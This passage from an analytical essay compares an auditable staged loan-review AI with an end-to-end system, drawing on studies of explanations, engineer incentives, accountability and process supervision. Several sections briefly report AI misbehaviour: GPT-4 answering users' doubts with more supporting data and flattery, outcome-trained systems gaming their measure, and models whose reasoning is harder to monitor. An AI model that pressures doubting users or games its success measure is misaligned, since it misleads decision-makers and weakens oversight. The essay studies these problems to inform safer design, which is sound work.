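Team A will argue that people can catch its system's mistakes because they can see how the system works. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested that idea in four experiments with a total of 3,800 online participants.

The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that computed each price as a weighted sum of the apartment's features. The researchers varied whether each participant saw the weights or only the predictions, and whether the model used two features or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and essentially the same predictions, so any difference in behavior came from how the researchers presented the model.

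People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. They were no more likely to follow it on ordinary apartments, although following it would have improved their estimates. The last apartment was unusual, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. Participants who could see that weight stayed closer to the bad prediction than those who saw only a black box. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result.

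Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra detail distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before seeing the model, and those who saw the weights then corrected its errors better than before. In the fourth, some participants were told in a note that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost vanished. People who saw the model's workings still needed something to direct their attention to the error.

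### Explanations written by language models

The apartment model at least used its weights to calculate its results. A language model writes Team B's memo to support a recommendation, and the memo may have little to do with how the model reached that recommendation. The memo will probably read well even if the recommendation is wrong.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how explanations and source links affect people's reliance on AI answers. They gave 308 US adults eight hard factual questions each, with answers from a fictional AI that was right half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

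| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Wanted to ask a follow-up when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 65% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 28% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 47% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 26% |

Explanations made people more willing to accept right answers and, to a lesser extent, wrong ones. They also sharply reduced how many people wanted to ask anything further. Participants rated the justification 5.52 out of 7 on average when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong, so they could not tell a good explanation from a bad one. Sources helped people reject wrong answers, even though participants opened a link only about a quarter of the time. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of that benefit.

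Agreement with wrong answers was high in every row because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong. Bankers reviewing a loan file should do much better. Still, the differences between the rows could matter in a demonstration. Suppose two of the recommendations shown are wrong, and an executive rejects each of these two as often as the participants rejected wrong answers. The executive would catch at least one error 53% of the time with sources alone, but only 31% of the time with an explanation alone.

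Explanations can nonetheless help people who use a reliable system. If an AI is right 90% of the time and people react as they did here, they will reach the right answer 72% of the time with explanations and 63% without. A persuasive memo could therefore help loan officers who work with a good system but mislead a committee trying to find out whether the system is good.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports a smaller experiment, with 25 people in each group, whose results are less clear than its conclusions suggest. High school graduates saw hard science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. An explanation that argued for the answer raised acceptance of right answers from 60% to 74% and of wrong answers from 54% to 58%. When the explanation argued both for and against the answer, people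 accepted 68% of right answers and 47% of wrong ones. They rated 72% of these two-sided explanations helpful, compared with 83% of the one-sided ones.

The differences on wrong answers are a few judgments in every hundred, so chance could easily explain them. Palod and colleagues also conclude that reasoning traces, the text some models generate before they answer, make people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it is correct. But in their data, people who saw the traces accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones.

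Explanations sometimes help people catch errors. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam, with an AI's help. They got 48.5% of the questions right when they saw only the AI's answer, and 72.5% when they also saw an explanation from a language model. With the explanation, they corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 27.5% without it. Explanations by human experts raised accuracy only to 55.5%.

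One plausible reason for the difference is that an LSAT question usually contains everything a reader needs to check the argument, while most people would have to look up a claim about human anatomy. A loan memo can be checked, but only by someone with the file open and time to read it.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) comes closer to that situation. Participants judged whether AI-generated answers were accurate, using a full document, a few passages found in it by a search tool, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. They worked faster with the passages than with the full document, at comparable quality. They were also quick with the explanation, but they relied on it too much and became less accurate. Team A's log, which links each figure to a page, resembles the passages, and Team B's memo resembles the explanation.

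### Whether executives behave differently

Many participants in these experiments were members of the public paid a few dollars for a short online task. Executives know their business, can ask a specialist for help and may have to answer for a failure. Some are as hard to impress as the radiologists who questioned the developers' labels.

Fluent AI output can mislead even experts. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and interview notes. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer.

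| Help from AI | Correct recommendations | Average coherence score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 5.86 |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 6.90 |
| GPT-4 and a guide to using it | 60% | 7.33 |

The group that was wrong most often produced the most coherent recommendations. These are group averages, so the wrong recommendations were not necessarily the most coherent ones. The researchers also designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, though it improved the consultants' work on other tasks. Current models are far better, so their errors should be rarer, but the remaining ones may not be easier for readers to spot.

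Executives may be vulnerable as well. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia a month ahead. Half then consulted ChatGPT, and half talked to one another. The ChatGPT group became more optimistic and more confident, and made worse forecasts. The accuracy result comes from one stock in one month, and the optimists might have done better if Nvidia's price had risen more. The rise in confidence is more relevant to the bank, because it happened before anyone knew the price.

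Executives probably react to fluent text much as the lay participants did, since professionals seem to have a similar weakness for it. But the lay experiments are a poor guide to what executives prefer. A participant who uses a slider to answer a question about vaccine allocation is thinking as a citizen, whereas a bank executive has to think about loan losses, regulators and the budget. None of these experiments had a group of managers choose between two systems with one system's sponsor in the room.

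Some evidence also suggests that managers make good use of results when they can see them. *Can Providing Algorithmic Performance Information Facilitate Humans’ Inventory Ordering Behaviors?* reports two field experiments in which managers ordered stock with an algorithm's help. Information about the algorithm's performance, both good and bad, improved their decisions.

### The log and the memo

Suppose both teams demonstrate their systems on the same file from a bakery that wants to borrow $200,000. Its tax return shows revenue of $640,000, but a blurred digit leads both teams' language models to read $840,000.

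Team A's checking program finds that the figure does not match the page, so the system stops and refers the file to a loan officer. The committee sees a table of figures with page numbers and a warning, but no recommendation. Team B's system writes a page of clear prose about the bakery's healthy sales and comfortable cash flow, and recommends approval. Team A's system has handled the file correctly, but it may look like the one that failed to someone who doesn't open the tax return.

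If the experiments are a good guide, the committee will also have fewer questions after reading the memo. An executive with doubts might ask Team B's model to justify the revenue figure, but that is a weak check. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants who worked on a similar brand case with GPT-4. When they questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 typically produced more data to support it, and it added apologies and flattery if they persisted. Newer models may concede more readily, but looking at the tax return would take a minute and settle the matter.

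Team A can make its log much easier to use. Executives can easily miss a mismatch on line 41 of a long log, but most will probably understand what the system has caught if the warning is at the top of the screen, next to an image of the blurred figure. The scorecard may still cause trouble because, unlike Team B's memo, it assigns points, and an executive with firm views on how many points ten years in business should earn can argue with it.

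Team A could also lead with its own memo, since the last step of its system already drafts reasons in fluent prose. That might persuade the committee in the same way as Team B's memo, but the executives might then fund the auditable system without ever opening the log.

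## Why builders and sponsors favor visible results

If executives can fund a system without opening its log, engineers have little reason to make the log good. How they spend their time depends on what earns them money and promotion, and on what their sponsor needs from them.

### Paying for half of the job

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out the standard economic model of jobs that an employer can measure only in part. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may neglect teaching creative thinking because the tests don't cover it.

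Suppose an engineer at the bank puts effort *e₁* into visible capability, such as fluent memos and correct answers on the demonstration files. She puts effort *e₂* into auditability, such as checks and log fields. The bank pays her a bonus of *β* for each unit of *e₁*. It pays nothing extra for *e₂*, which nobody measures. Both kinds of work are equally tiring, and the total cost to her is ½(*e₁* + *e₂*)². She therefore maximizes

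*βe₁ − ½(e₁ + e₂)²*

The builder sets *e₂*, her effort on auditability, to 0 because that effort costs her something and earns her nothing. One more unit of capability earns her a bonus of *β* and costs her *e₁*, her current level of effort on capability, so she stops when *e₁* = *β*. Doubling the bonus doubles her effort on capability and leaves her effort on auditability at zero.

This explains neglect, but it doesn't yet show that the bonus reduces auditability, because without a bonus this engineer would do no work at all. The harm depends on Holmstrom and Milgrom's further assumption that people will do some work for a fixed salary. Suppose the engineer is happiest working 40 hours a week, so that her cost is ½(*e₁* + *e₂* − 40)². On salary alone she works 40 hours and doesn't mind how she divides them, so her manager can ask for 15 hours on auditability.

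| Bonus per hour of capability work | Hours on capability | Hours on auditability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 15 |
| 1 | 41 | 0 |
| 5 | 45 | 0 |

Even the smallest bonus eliminates the work on auditability. With a bonus of 5, the bank gains 20 hours of capability work and loses 15 hours of auditability work. Even before paying the bonus, the bank is worse off if an hour of auditability work is worth more than about 1.3 times as much as an hour of capability work.

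Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if a job is worthless when its unmeasured part is neglected, a fixed wage is better than any bonus tied to measured output, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. Building a loan system is such a job if the bank's validators would certainly reject it without an audit trail. But many internal tools are useful without one, and a bonus for capability may make sense for the people who build them.

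The sudden drop to zero also depends on the two tasks being perfectly interchangeable to the engineer. If she takes some pride in a clean log, a small bonus will cost the bank fewer hours. For such cases, leaving aside the cost of making her bear risk, the best bonus is

*β = V₁ − kV₂*

Here *V₁* is the value of another hour on capability, *V₂* is the value of another hour on auditability, and *k* is the number of auditability hours that each extra capability hour displaces. If *V₁* is $100, *V₂* is $150, and each extra capability hour displaces half an hour of auditability, the best bonus is $25. If capability work displaces no auditability work, the best bonus is $100.

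*k* can even be negative. Team A's intermediate checks help it find extraction errors, which also improves its demonstration, so an engineer trying to improve accuracy might add more checks. Team B has no intermediate steps to check, so rewarding it for accuracy is less likely to make its system more auditable as well.

Employers seem to hold back bonuses when important parts of a job are hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, where franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales but managers of company-owned stores typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. An employer can also give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. Banks do something similar by keeping validators independent of builders. But a validator can't easily add checkable steps to a system that someone else designed without them.

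Removing bonuses may not remove the incentive to favor visible results. Engineers on a flat salary still compete for promotion, and a successful demonstration is easier to mention in a performance review than an error that never reached a customer.

### Why prevention earns little credit

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) uses four feedback loops to explain why organizations keep neglecting work that would prevent problems. The title comes from a remark by an engineer at a car company.

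The first two loops are the obvious responses to missing a target. Managers can get people to work harder, which raises output immediately, or improve the process so that every later hour produces more. The gains from improvement last longer but take more time to appear, from a few months for something simple, such as the yield of a machine, to what can be several years for product development.

When people run out of spare hours, they take time from maintenance, training and documentation. This shortcuts loop works at first because a neglected process takes a while to deteriorate. Once it does, output falls and managers apply more pressure, which leaves even less time for improvement. Repenning and Sterman call this downward version of the reinvestment loop the capability trap. In the upward version, a better process frees up time for more improvement.

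Team A could easily fall into it. Three weeks before the demonstration, the system still misreads too many files, so the engineers stop writing checks and spend all their time on prompts. The demonstration goes well. Months later, the system makes errors that nobody can trace because the log lacks the necessary fields, and searching for the causes takes up the time the engineers had meant to spend on the log.

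Managers may draw the wrong lesson when pressure raises output. In Repenning and Sterman's example, a manager's pressure leads each worker to spend six more hours a week on production. Two of those hours come from shorter breaks and less web surfing, and four from skipped improvement work. The manager sees only the six hours, concludes that the staff had been slacking, and overestimates the benefit of pressure by a factor of three.

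The trap also affects who gets promoted. Companies that depend on last-minute rescues tend to reward the rescuers, who then favor people like themselves. Engineers whose checks catch problems early have no rescue to be credited for. One project leader told Repenning and Sterman that he had got where he was by delivering programs under duress.

The field evidence comes from more than a dozen case studies in industries including semiconductors, chemicals and cars. A 1991 study at the chemical company Du Pont found that it spent 10% to 30% more on maintenance than the industry leaders, relative to plant value, yet its plants ran 10% to 15% less of the time. Du Pont then used a role-playing game to teach staff the benefits of planned maintenance.

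| | Plants that adopted the program | 23 comparable plants that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in time between pump failures per doubling of operating experience | 12% | 5% |
| Change in direct maintenance costs | Down 20% | Up 7% |

A BP oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, began using the same game in 1994. Its maintenance costs rose 30% in the first six months, but the average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. BP had announced plans to close the refinery, but another company bought it in 1998 and kept it open.

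These results suggest that prevention works, but they don't isolate its effect. Nobody assigned Du Pont's plants to the program at random, so the ones that adopted it may have been better managed or more eager to change. The results also come from maintenance, where a company can count pump failures. The closest parallel to an AI project is a product development group that wanted a library of reusable designs and software. Engineers finished their own projects faster by not documenting their work, and the library never delivered the reuse the group had hoped for.

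### Collecting the credit before the failures

If a sponsor at the Lima refinery had needed to renew their budget after six months, they would have had little to show except a bigger maintenance bill. At the bank, by contrast, the sponsor gets credit for Team B's demonstration within weeks, while a badly judged loan may take a couple of years to go wrong.

If a sponsor has a 30% chance of changing jobs in any year and the bad loans appear after two years, there is a 49% chance that the sponsor will still be in the post when they appear. If the blame falls on whoever holds the job then, the sponsor gets all of the early credit but only about half of the expected blame. Annual budgets have a similar effect if the bank renews the sponsor's funding before the validators start their review.

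This argument is much stronger for failures that emerge in use than for those that reviewers catch. If model risk management is likely to reject Team B's system within six months, the sponsor will probably still be around to explain the rejection, and so has a selfish reason to ask about the audit trail now.

There is little direct evidence on how often sponsors escape in this way. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) found that technology companies reorganize their teams often. One intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't get the knowledge he needed to avoid repeating old projects. This is good evidence that reorganizations destroy institutional memory, but it doesn't show that sponsors benefit.

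Once the bank has funded a prototype, the money already spent can make it harder to cancel. Suppose Team B's system has cost $2 million and needs another $1 million to pass the review, while Team A could finish an equally valuable system for $700,000. The bank should switch, because the $2 million is gone either way. But if the sponsor has told the board that Team B's system will be in use by the summer, switching would embarrass the sponsor, who would have to admit a mistake in public. That gives the sponsor a reason to stay with Team B, since the extra $300,000 would come out of the bank's budget.

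A sponsor may also keep defending a weak prototype because they hear about its problems late. In every organization Repenning and Sterman studied, engineers routinely hid serious design problems from their managers. At one company, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club". They each overstated their progress and hoped someone else's problem would come out first, giving them time to catch up.

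### What staff who argue for review report

*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives some idea of how these incentives work in practice. It draws on interviews in late 2019 with 26 people at 19 organizations who worked on responsible AI, a field that covers fairness, explainability and accountability. Eleven did this work as volunteers outside their official jobs. Employers most commonly measured interviewees on work that brought in revenue, and several interviewees had trouble fitting responsible AI into their performance reviews.

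Some interviewees said their organizations rewarded complex technical solutions whether or not anyone needed them. An engineer there would gain little by proposing a short scorecard. Another interviewee had to keep reminding colleagues that some prototypes were built for particular regions and never meant to be scaled up.

Ali and colleagues conducted 25 interviews, mostly with ethics staff at technology companies. Product teams usually welcomed the ethics staff in principle but put launch dates first. Teams often consulted them only after training a model, when changes were hard to make. Consultations at the design stage went better. At a company that depended on user engagement, an intern was assigned to find proof that the company would lose more money without a safeguard than with it, but he never saw evidence that strong. One staff member had learned to avoid the words "fairness" and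 "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product.

Both studies draw mainly on accounts from people who were arguing for ethical review in general, which overlaps only partly with auditability. A product manager might describe some of the same refusals as sensible decisions about a weak proposal.

Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, studied product managers through 25 interviews and a survey of 303 people. Ethics staff tend to see product managers as gatekeepers who decide whether a concern gets attention, but the managers saw themselves as upholding standards set by more senior people. They could review their own team's work or protect private data without much support, but audits and delayed launches required incentives from the organization.

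Commitment from leaders and written principles made some responsible practices up to 14 times more likely, according to Smith and colleagues. That figure is the largest of several estimates and is based on what managers reported about themselves. Companies with committed leaders may also differ in other ways, such as having more staff to do the audits. Still, the finding suggests that changing what executives ask for would help a bank more than lecturing its product managers.

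The most recent broad evidence is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies. More than 120 of them mention that companies often give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Many report that leaders push back when responsible AI work costs money or delays a launch. The problem is worse at startups, which are often fighting to survive.

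But Deng and colleagues also found improvement. Since 2023, more studies have described explainability as a routine part of development, whereas earlier ones found staff improvising. A few report that good documentation, which employers used to ignore, now counts toward some employees' performance targets. Customer interest and the prospect of regulation also help staff win support from leaders. Banks are heavily regulated, so Team A may have an easier time at one than at a typical software company.

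Only two of the 161 studies ran controlled experiments, and most relied on interviews. The studies are good evidence that staff feel these pressures, but they can't show how many systems would have been more auditable under different incentives.

Many executives presumably feel pressure from their boards to show results from AI, but academic evidence of this is even harder to find. The closest is a survey, *Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering* (2026), in which 58% of software engineering researchers felt pressure to link their work to generative AI or to collaborate with AI researchers. One said that a project proposal had to mention the technology or its author would be irrelevant. Executives may face similar pressure, but their situation is very different from that of researchers who depend on grants.

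### Judging people by process or by outcome

The bank could respond by changing what it holds the sponsor accountable for. It could judge the sponsor by what the system achieves, such as faster decisions and fewer bad loans (outcome accountability), or by how the sponsor chose the system, such as whether anyone tested it on randomly chosen files (process accountability).

*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews experiments that compare holding people accountable for how they decide with holding them accountable for the results. Process accountability did well in many of them. People who had to explain how they reached a decision searched for information more thoroughly and gave better-calibrated probabilities. In one experiment, by Simonson and Staw, they were also less likely to increase their commitment because of sunk costs, so process accountability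 might help a sponsor who can't give up Team B's prototype.

But the advantage depended on the task. In another experiment, outcome accountability made people worse at simple analytical tasks but better at tasks that required judging many features as a whole. Choosing between two AI systems probably involves both kinds of task.

Patil and colleagues also doubt that the laboratory results carry over to companies. Participants in the experiments usually didn't know what procedure their evaluators would approve of, so the safest course was to think carefully. Employees generally do know, so it is safest for them to follow the approved procedure even when it is a bad one. If the result is poor, they can say they did what was required. Staff in the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed had a related fear that their reviews would become box-ticking exercises.

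At the bank, this defensiveness could favor Team A. Its scorecard is familiar and easy to justify, so an executive worried about blame might choose it even if Team B's system makes clearly better decisions. Heavy process accountability might therefore lead organizations to choose auditable systems when they shouldn't.

Holding people accountable for their methods may also discourage new ideas. Patil and colleagues argue that it leads people to concentrate on duties and compliance, while people accountable for results are more willing to experiment. They base this mainly on psychological theory rather than on measured innovation inside companies. There is better evidence that people become less creative when close monitoring signals distrust.

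A mixed system is the natural compromise. Some financial firms limit the risks their investment staff may take, then reward them for returns within those limits. The bank could likewise require every figure in a recommendation to link to a page in the loan file, then fund the qualifying system that performs best. Patil and colleagues warn that mixed systems often go wrong because people given two goals concentrate on one. A fixed requirement is somewhat safer than a second bonus, since the engineers can't trade it away for a better demonstration.

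### The case for rewarding visible results

Executives may have good reasons to favor visible results. They have more proposals than they can fund, and paperwork is easy to fake. According to Patil and colleagues, managers often assume that process accountability is easier to game than outcome accountability. Some engineers told Repenning and Sterman that they had worked around an official process while appearing to follow it.

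Building the prototype first can also save money. Suppose the bank has ten ideas, and only two of them will work. Each prototype costs $50,000, and making a system auditable from the start adds $200,000. Making all ten prototypes auditable from the start costs $2.5 million. Building ten bare prototypes costs $500,000, and the bank then needs to make only the two successful ones auditable. Even if adding auditability late costs three times as much, the total is $1.7 million.

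In general, waiting is cheaper as long as

*cost of adding auditability later < cost of building it in ÷ share of prototypes that work*

If two in ten prototypes succeed, the bank can afford to pay up to five times as much for auditability later, but only 1.25 times as much if eight in ten succeed. The argument for adding auditability later gets weaker as AI models improve and more prototypes succeed.

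It also depends on the demonstration showing which ideas work, which a few hand-picked files may not do. The effort needed to add auditability varies widely. Logging is easy to add, but giving Team B's system checkable steps would mean building something close to Team A's.

The larger risk is that the bank never pays for the second stage. After a successful demonstration, the prototype seems to work, the sponsor has promised a launch date, and the engineers would rather add features than checks. If the bank wants to fund prototypes on visible results alone, it should set aside the money for auditability when it approves them, before anyone promises a launch date.

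## When the end-to-end design performs better

A bank that funds Team B may be choosing the better system. If so, Team A loses on merit, and neither the demonstration nor the sponsor is needed to explain the decision. End-to-end designs have already replaced decomposed ones in whole fields of AI, so this possibility is worth testing seriously.

### Supervising steps or results

In 2022 Ought argued for building AI systems out of steps that people understand and supervising each step, instead of training the whole system on its final results. One reason was that many important tasks have no results to train on. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them. They couldn't launch a thousand telescopes and keep the best design. Long-range forecasting and government policy have the same problem. Ought also argued that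 a system trained on a measure of success may learn to score well without doing the task well, and that this gets more dangerous as systems become more capable.

In small-business lending, the bank has to wait to find out whether borrowers repay, and it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Training Team B's system to agree with past underwriters would be quicker than waiting for repayment data, but would also teach it their mistakes.

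Ought also explained why a decomposed design tends not to stay decomposed. Engineers start with meaningful steps, track one overall measure, and then adjust all the steps together to improve it. At the bank, they might connect the extraction step to the scorecard and tune both until the final recommendations improve. If restaurants default more often than other businesses, the extraction step could learn to underreport their revenue by 10%. The tuning would reward this error because it improves the recommendations, but an auditor would find that the revenue figure no longer matched the tax return.

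MuZero, an AI system that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level, has parts that are harder to interpret than they seem. One of its three neural networks looks like a model of the game, because it takes a position and a move and produces the next position. But MuZero's designers trained all three networks together to win, so that network need not represent anything a player would recognize.

End-to-end training has strong historical support. Computer vision and language processing both began with more structured systems, which Ought conceded were now much worse on standard benchmarks. A plausible reason is that nobody knows the right steps for recognizing a dog in a photograph. An engineer who tells a system to look for edges, then ears, then a tail throws away information that a neural network could have used. Loan analysis is different because bankers have long calculated ratios by hand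 and know why each one matters.

Better performance may not be the only reason for the shift, though. According to Ought, leading AI companies had better tools for training on results than for collecting feedback on steps, and their researchers tended to favor training on results even where it worked worse.

Some designs fall in between. WebGPT, a system that answers questions by searching the web, keeps separate steps for searching and answering but learns its search strategy from ratings of the final answers. The bank could similarly keep each step's task fixed and tune only the scorecard's points on repayment data. An auditor could still check the extracted figures against the file.

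### Are more steps easier to understand?

Ivan Vendrov, replying to Ought, doubted that process-based systems stay easier to reason about, debug and make safe as they grow more complex. If he knew what a machine-learning system was trained to produce, and in what environment, he thought he could probably predict its failures better than those of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. It is probably also easier to search automatically for inputs that break the trained system. It might therefore be better to use scarce human attention to specify the right result than to improve complicated steps.

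The failed agent runs described earlier partly support Vendrov, because automated methods usually could not identify the step that caused the failure, even with complete records. But Team A's system has five steps with narrow jobs, which makes it far simpler than thousands of lines of code. Vendrov's approach also needs a good measure of the result. It suits a system that sorts incoming mail much better than one that recommends loans, because staff know the same day whether a letter reached the right department.

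Ought hoped that a decomposed system could protect its own structure by including a component that rejects any change that would blur the other components' roles. A commenter on Ought's post asked why the system's maintainers would want such a component when they would be under strong pressure to tune everything for the final result. The commenter thought modular designs were more likely to survive because they can be cheaper. A general vision network can serve many robots, so each robot's maker doesn't have to pay to train one. Team A's extraction step could likewise serve the bank's mortgage and car-loan departments, and this reuse might protect it more than any argument about audits.

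### The arithmetic of five steps

If each of Team A's five steps is right 97% of the time, and a file comes out right only when all five are, then the system handles

*0.97⁵ = 85.9%*

of files correctly. Team B's single model gets 90% right. Without any human review, Team B therefore has the better system, even though each of Team A's steps is more reliable than Team B's model.

Human review changes which team's system performs better. Suppose reviewers check each of Team A's steps and correct 80% of the errors, which cuts each step's error rate from 3% to 0.6%. Team B's reviewers see only the finished recommendation and catch 30% of its errors.

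*Team A: (1 − 0.03 × 0.2)⁵ = 97.0%*

*Team B: 1 − 0.10 × 0.7 = 93.0%*

If Team A stays at 97.0% accuracy, Team B overtakes it once Team B's model is right more than about 95.8% of the time before review, because review catches 30% of the remaining errors.

Team A's lead depends heavily on reviewers catching 80% of the errors in its steps. If they catch only 30%, Team A finishes at 89.9%, behind Team B. They need to catch about 52% for Team A to match Team B. In the apartment-price experiments, people who saw a model's weights were worse at correcting a bad prediction, so the bank can't assume that visible steps lead to good review. But comparing an extracted figure with the tax return is much easier than noticing an odd weight, and a program can do most of the comparison.

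The formula also assumes that errors are independent, so it probably underestimates Team A's accuracy. Errors tend to cluster on messy files. If all five steps failed on the same 3% of files, Team A would get 97% right before any review. Some errors are also harmless, because a slightly wrong revenue figure may earn the same number of points. Finally, the formula treats the checking step as another possible point of failure, although that step is meant to catch extraction errors.

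Other assumptions favor Team A, namely that reviewers look at every step of every file, never get tired, never replace a right answer with a wrong one, and cost nothing.

Errors can also accumulate in a black box's inputs. In *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, Rudin calculates that if staff have a 1% chance of mistyping each of the 137 entries in a COMPAS survey, the survey has a 75% chance of containing at least one mistake. Team B's system doesn't require typing, but misreading a figure can do the same damage as mistyping it.

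### What better models change

A better language model helps Team B with the entire task. It helps Team A only with extraction and drafting, because its other three steps are ordinary code and a scorecard. The results below assume that the review rates stay the same and that those three steps don't improve.

| Language-model errors | Team A after review | Team B after review |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 97.0% | 93.0% |
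| Halved | 97.6% | 96.5% |
| Quartered | 97.9% | 98.3% |

Even a perfect language model would leave Team A at 98.2%. This limit is partly artificial, since code that divides one number by another should fail far less than 3% of the time. The scorecard is a more serious limit, because a better language model won't help if the scorecard gives too many points for years in business.

If all five of Team A's steps improve as quickly as Team B's model, Team A stays ahead, but its lead shrinks from 4 percentage points to 1 by the time error rates have fallen to a quarter of their original level. If checking the steps takes ten minutes longer per file than checking a finished memo, the bank at first spends about 4 extra hours of staff time for each error it avoids, and later about 17. The auditable system would still be more accurate, but the bank could reasonably decide that the difference was no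 longer worth the money, at least on small loans.

The underwriting experiment by Richardson and colleagues offers some evidence on whether this is happening. Replacing GPT-4o mini with the stronger GPT-5.2 raised the single model's score by 4.2 percentage points and the staged pipeline's by only 1.4. The gap narrowed, as the arithmetic predicts, but with 635 applications the change could be due to chance. With GPT-5.2, the pipeline still scored about 9 points higher than the single model, so the stronger model did not make the stages unnecessary on this task.

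Unlike the single-pass model in that experiment, an agent that chose its own steps could go back to the tax return when two figures disagreed and skip checks that a simple file doesn't need. It might well beat the single pass without anyone designing a pipeline. But it may take different steps on every file, which makes it hard for a reviewer to check the same thing each time or measure how often a particular step fails. Reading the agent's own account of its work is an increasingly poor substitute for those checks. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

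### The FICO challenge

Team A's scorecard raises an older dispute about whether a model that people can follow has to be less accurate. The best-known test in lending is the 2018 Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, run by the credit-scoring company FICO. Entrants received about 10,000 anonymized applications for home equity credit lines, each with 23 facts about the applicant's credit history. They had to predict which applicants would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years, and explain the predictions.

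The team led from Duke University built a two-layer additive model. It sorts the 23 facts into ten groups, called subscales, such as delinquency and length of credit history. Each subscale awards points for ranges of values. An applicant whose external risk estimate (a summary of other risk markers) is below 64 gets 1.8 risk points, for example, while one at 81 or above gets −1.1. Each subscale turns its points into its own probability of default, *r*, and the second layer combines the ten probabilities:

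*risk = σ(b + α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ + … + α₁₀r₁₀)*

The weights *α*, which cannot be negative, show how much each subscale matters, *b* is a constant, and *σ* converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The team put similar limits on the points so that, for instance, a longer record of missed payments cannot lower the predicted risk.

*A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* compares this model with many others. "Binned" models received the facts already sorted into the Duke team's ranges.

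| Model | Can a person follow it? | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke two-layer additive model | Yes | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost), binned | No | 73.2% | 0.800 |
| Two-layer neural network, binned | No | 73.1% | 0.800 |
| Logistic regression, binned | Yes | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost), original data | No | 70.9% | 0.782 |
| Two-rule method used by IBM | Yes | 71.1% | 0.621 |

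The first four are effectively tied. The Duke model's lead over the best black boxes is less than one percentage point, and its accuracy varied by about two points from one test sample to another. The Duke researchers also ran the rival models themselves, so they may have tuned their own more carefully. Sorting into ranges matters more than the choice among the top models, since it raised XGBoost's accuracy by 2.3 points. The tie is more believable because an outside paper on IBM's explanation software, *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2021), puts the best accuracy of any model on this data at around 74%.

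The Duke team lost first prize to an even simpler model from IBM Research, so the result does not count against interpretability. Arya and colleagues describe the winning entry as two rules with three conditions each, and about 72% accurate. A loan officer could apply it by hand. Second place went to a New York University team built around summer undergraduates, according to NYU Tandon's *Summer Undergraduate Research Students Score Big in the FICO Challenge*, and the Duke team received a separate recognition award.

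IBM's win is weak evidence of its model's accuracy. FICO's judges gave data scientists the explanations without the model's predictions and asked them to work out what the model would predict. The score was based 70% on how often they were right and 30% on how quickly they answered. A model with six conditions has a large advantage in such a test. A lender would have to weigh that simplicity against a loss of about two percentage points of accuracy, or about 200 more wrong predictions in every 10,000.

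It would also lose much of its ability to rank applicants, because two rules can only sort people into two groups. The AUC of 0.62 probably exaggerates this weakness. About half of the applicants defaulted, so a yes-or-no rule that is right 71% of the time should have an AUC of about 0.71. The Duke team may have scored the method differently. Even an AUC of 0.71 would be well below those of the other models.

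Both sides of the dispute have misdescribed the contest. The Inclusive Design Research Centre's account treats a single interpretable entry as a breach of the rules, but the winner's model was interpretable too. The Duke team's original paper, Chen, Lin and colleagues' *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), says only that the guidelines asked for explanations, not necessarily for an interpretable model. On the other side, Skeptric's *Interpretable models with Cynthia Rudin* (2020), a critic's blog post, wrongly says interpretable models "didn't even win" the contest.

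The Duke paper also raises a commercial reason for preferring black boxes. The researchers wondered whether FICO might benefit from a "secret sauce", and thought companies usually don't want to publish a model that anyone can follow. Secrecy could matter a lot to a business that sells scores, but it matters much less to the example bank, which can show its scorecard to its own validators without showing it to competitors.

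### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

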